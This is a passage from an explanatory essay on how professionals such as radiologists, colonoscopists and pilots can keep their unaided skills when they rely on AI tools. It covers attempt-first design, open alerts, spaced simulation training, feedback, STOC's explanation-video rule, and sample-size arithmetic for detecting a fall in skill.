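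A professional may try less hard on her first attempt if she expects the AI to catch what she misses, as the mammogram readers who expected AI support may have done. Making an attempt before seeing the AI's answer is also hard in live work. Colonoscopy software could wait a few seconds before marking a polyp so the doctor can try to spot it first, but by then the camera might have moved past it.

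### Alerts that leave the decision open

Even when AI has to step in during the work, it can leave part of the judgement to the professional. In a Time essay, Murali Doraiswamy and Marc Benioff propose that software should highlight an area of a scan with the prompt "check this region carefully" instead of reporting a bleed. Apollo Hospitals, India's largest private health system, recently began using a tool built on this approach to guide doctors in preventing heart attacks. Its previous tool gave each patient a single risk score. Benioff runs a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that better design can solve the problem.

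Such an alert still shows the radiologist where to look. If her hardest task is noticing a faint distortion, it might be better to flag the whole image for a second reading. She would then have to search the image herself, though she would take longer and might still miss the cancer.

The alerts in the chess experiment worked similarly, but both groups of students received them, so the experiment cannot show how much the alerts contributed.

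AI tools can also show how colleagues handled similar cases. In the radiation-oncology study, researchers added a display to RadPlan that recorded who had accepted or changed a plan, when and why. Staff reported that the display helped them avoid following the AI blindly and sharpened their manual skills. These are impressions rather than test results, but the display gave staff a reason to question a plan while still using the AI.

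### Simulation and refresher training

Simulation can meet more of Ericsson's conditions for deliberate practice than ordinary work can, and it can be simple. A radiologist can practice on old mammograms with known diagnoses. In the AAMC's article, the physician Robert Wachter notes that airline pilots have to pass simulator tests every six months. He suggests that AI tools for doctors should periodically test or coach the user instead of only giving answers.

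Experts may need little time to refresh a faded skill. RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis in which flying skill returned to as much as 75% of proficiency after five minutes of practice. But a pilot whose autopilot fails near the ground doesn't have five minutes to practice, so she has to refresh the skill beforehand.

Research on learning suggests that the training should come in short sessions spread over the year. British postal workers who learned to type in short, spaced sessions retained the skill better. A radiologist could read ten test mammograms a week instead of 500 in an annual course. If the ten took an hour, they would fill 2.5% of a 40-hour week. AI reduced the reading workload by 44% in the Swedish screening trial, so a hospital could take that hour from the time AI saves. Some of the radiation-oncology staff wanted their hospital to use the time RadPlan saved for training.

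Practice cases also have to be unfamiliar. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the required hand-flown exercises so well that these may not measure their underlying skill. It recommends unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no automatic guidance. Radiologists likewise need new mammograms to practice on, because they will eventually remember the answers if they read the same 50 every year.

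Simulators cannot reproduce all the conditions of real work. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey that Halldale describes, calls them "very forgiving" and notes that real flights add weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise. He thinks pilots also need real flights to build confidence. Reading mammograms depends much less on these conditions, so simulation should suit radiologists better than surgeons or pilots.

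### Feedback on unaided results

A hospital could help a radiologist learn from the cancers she misses by saving her first judgements and matching them with later diagnoses. Some of this feedback would arrive a year or more later, when she had forgotten the image, so the hospital would have to show her the image again. The AI can give her feedback immediately, but it is sometimes wrong.

Airline pilots' fear of flight-data monitoring suggests that it matters who sees the results. In RadPlan, only clinicians could see the records of who had changed a treatment plan and why, and they could hide their names. Such privacy makes honest practice easier, but a hospital also needs to know if a doctor has become unsafe. It could keep everyday results private and require every doctor to pass a separate test, as airlines do with pilots.

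### Hospital safeguards and a conference's video rule

Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American health system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Such a review can screen out unsuitable tools but cannot control how trainees use the approved ones, and how learners used AI seemed to matter a great deal in the trials.

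STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires every paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers without understanding them. Tsim and colleagues cite a similar case in medicine, in which a second-year resident handed in a flawless AI-written note about a patient but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

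Requiring professionals to explain their AI-assisted work takes little effort and lets them keep using AI. But they can rehearse an explanation, and following a proof is easier than finding one. The requirement therefore protects their understanding more than their ability to work without AI.

### Measuring unaided skill

A hospital can tell whether these measures work only by testing people without AI, because their own impressions are a poor substitute. The Inspector General's audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, the 30 pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs, all below the standard.

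Ordinary results are also less informative than they seem, because chance affects them so much. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, the decline in the Polish study. It uses the usual 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The number of unaided colonoscopies it needs in each period is roughly

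*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. This gives 7.84 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036, or about 820. A slightly more exact formula gives 825.

The 19 Polish doctors together did nearly 825 colonoscopies in the first three months, but each averaged only about 42. At that rate, one doctor would need about five years to reach 825, and at least another five for the second period. Even a doctor who did 500 unaided colonoscopies a year would need about 20 months for each period. If her detection rate fell by only three percentage points, she would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period, so the decline could easily go unnoticed for most of her career.

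Standard test cases are much more efficient. Most of the patients in whom a doctor finds no adenoma may not have one, so their colonoscopies reveal little about her skill. Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma. If her detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, the share of those patients in whom she finds one falls from 71% to 56%. If every test recording contains an adenoma, the hospital needs only about 160 recordings in each period to detect this decline, and she could watch them over a few weeks. The hospital would also have to include some recordings without adenomas, to make sure that she was not simply reporting one every time.

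The hospital has to give the first test before it introduces the AI. It also needs two sets of recordings of equal difficulty, so that doctors do not see the same ones twice. Half the doctors should start with each set, in case one is harder. Doctors at a hospital without AI could take the same tests for comparison.

Test cases measure what a doctor can do, which may differ from what she usually does. When software records her first answer before showing its own, the hospital can compare her everyday first answers with her test results. If a radiologist scores as well as ever on test mammograms but misses more in her everyday first answers, she has probably become less attentive rather than less skilled.

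### The risk to patients

When doctors practise without AI, they could miss adenomas that they would have found with it. In the 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in about eight fewer patients per hundred without AI. By a rough calculation, a doctor who switches AI off for one colonoscopy in ten will find adenomas in about 0.8 fewer patients per hundred overall. To make up for this, the practice would have to raise her detection rate in the other nine-tenths by about 0.9 percentage points. The Polish and Japanese studies leave it unclear whether it would. Even if it did, the patients examined without AI would bear the added risk of a missed adenoma, while other patients benefited.

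Wachter accepts that doctors will lose some skills, but in AAMC's article he argues that holding AI back also does harm, because it prolongs a health system that already fails many patients.

Simulation avoids most of this problem. With real patients, AI can act as a second reader. The doctor records her own findings, and the AI then checks the case before she decides. This is easy with a mammogram, because the image stays the same. During a colonoscopy, a nurse could watch the AI's marks on a separate screen and tell the doctor if she passed over a marked spot, though the hospital would need a nurse free to do this.

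An AI used as a second reader can also mislead doctors, as it did in Taib's test of British radiologists. A doctor might abandon a correct finding because the AI had marked nothing. A hospital could require her to ask a colleague before dropping her own finding. That would protect some patients from the AI's mistakes, but it would take more staff time and might lead to more unnecessary follow-up.

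Doctors could also follow the FAA's approach and work without AI only when the risk is low, practicing for dangerous situations in a simulator. But low-risk cases are often easy ones, which provide the least practice. Switching off a better tool is therefore easiest to justify for skills that doctors cannot practice in a simulator and that patients will still need when the AI fails, such as taking over an operation by hand.
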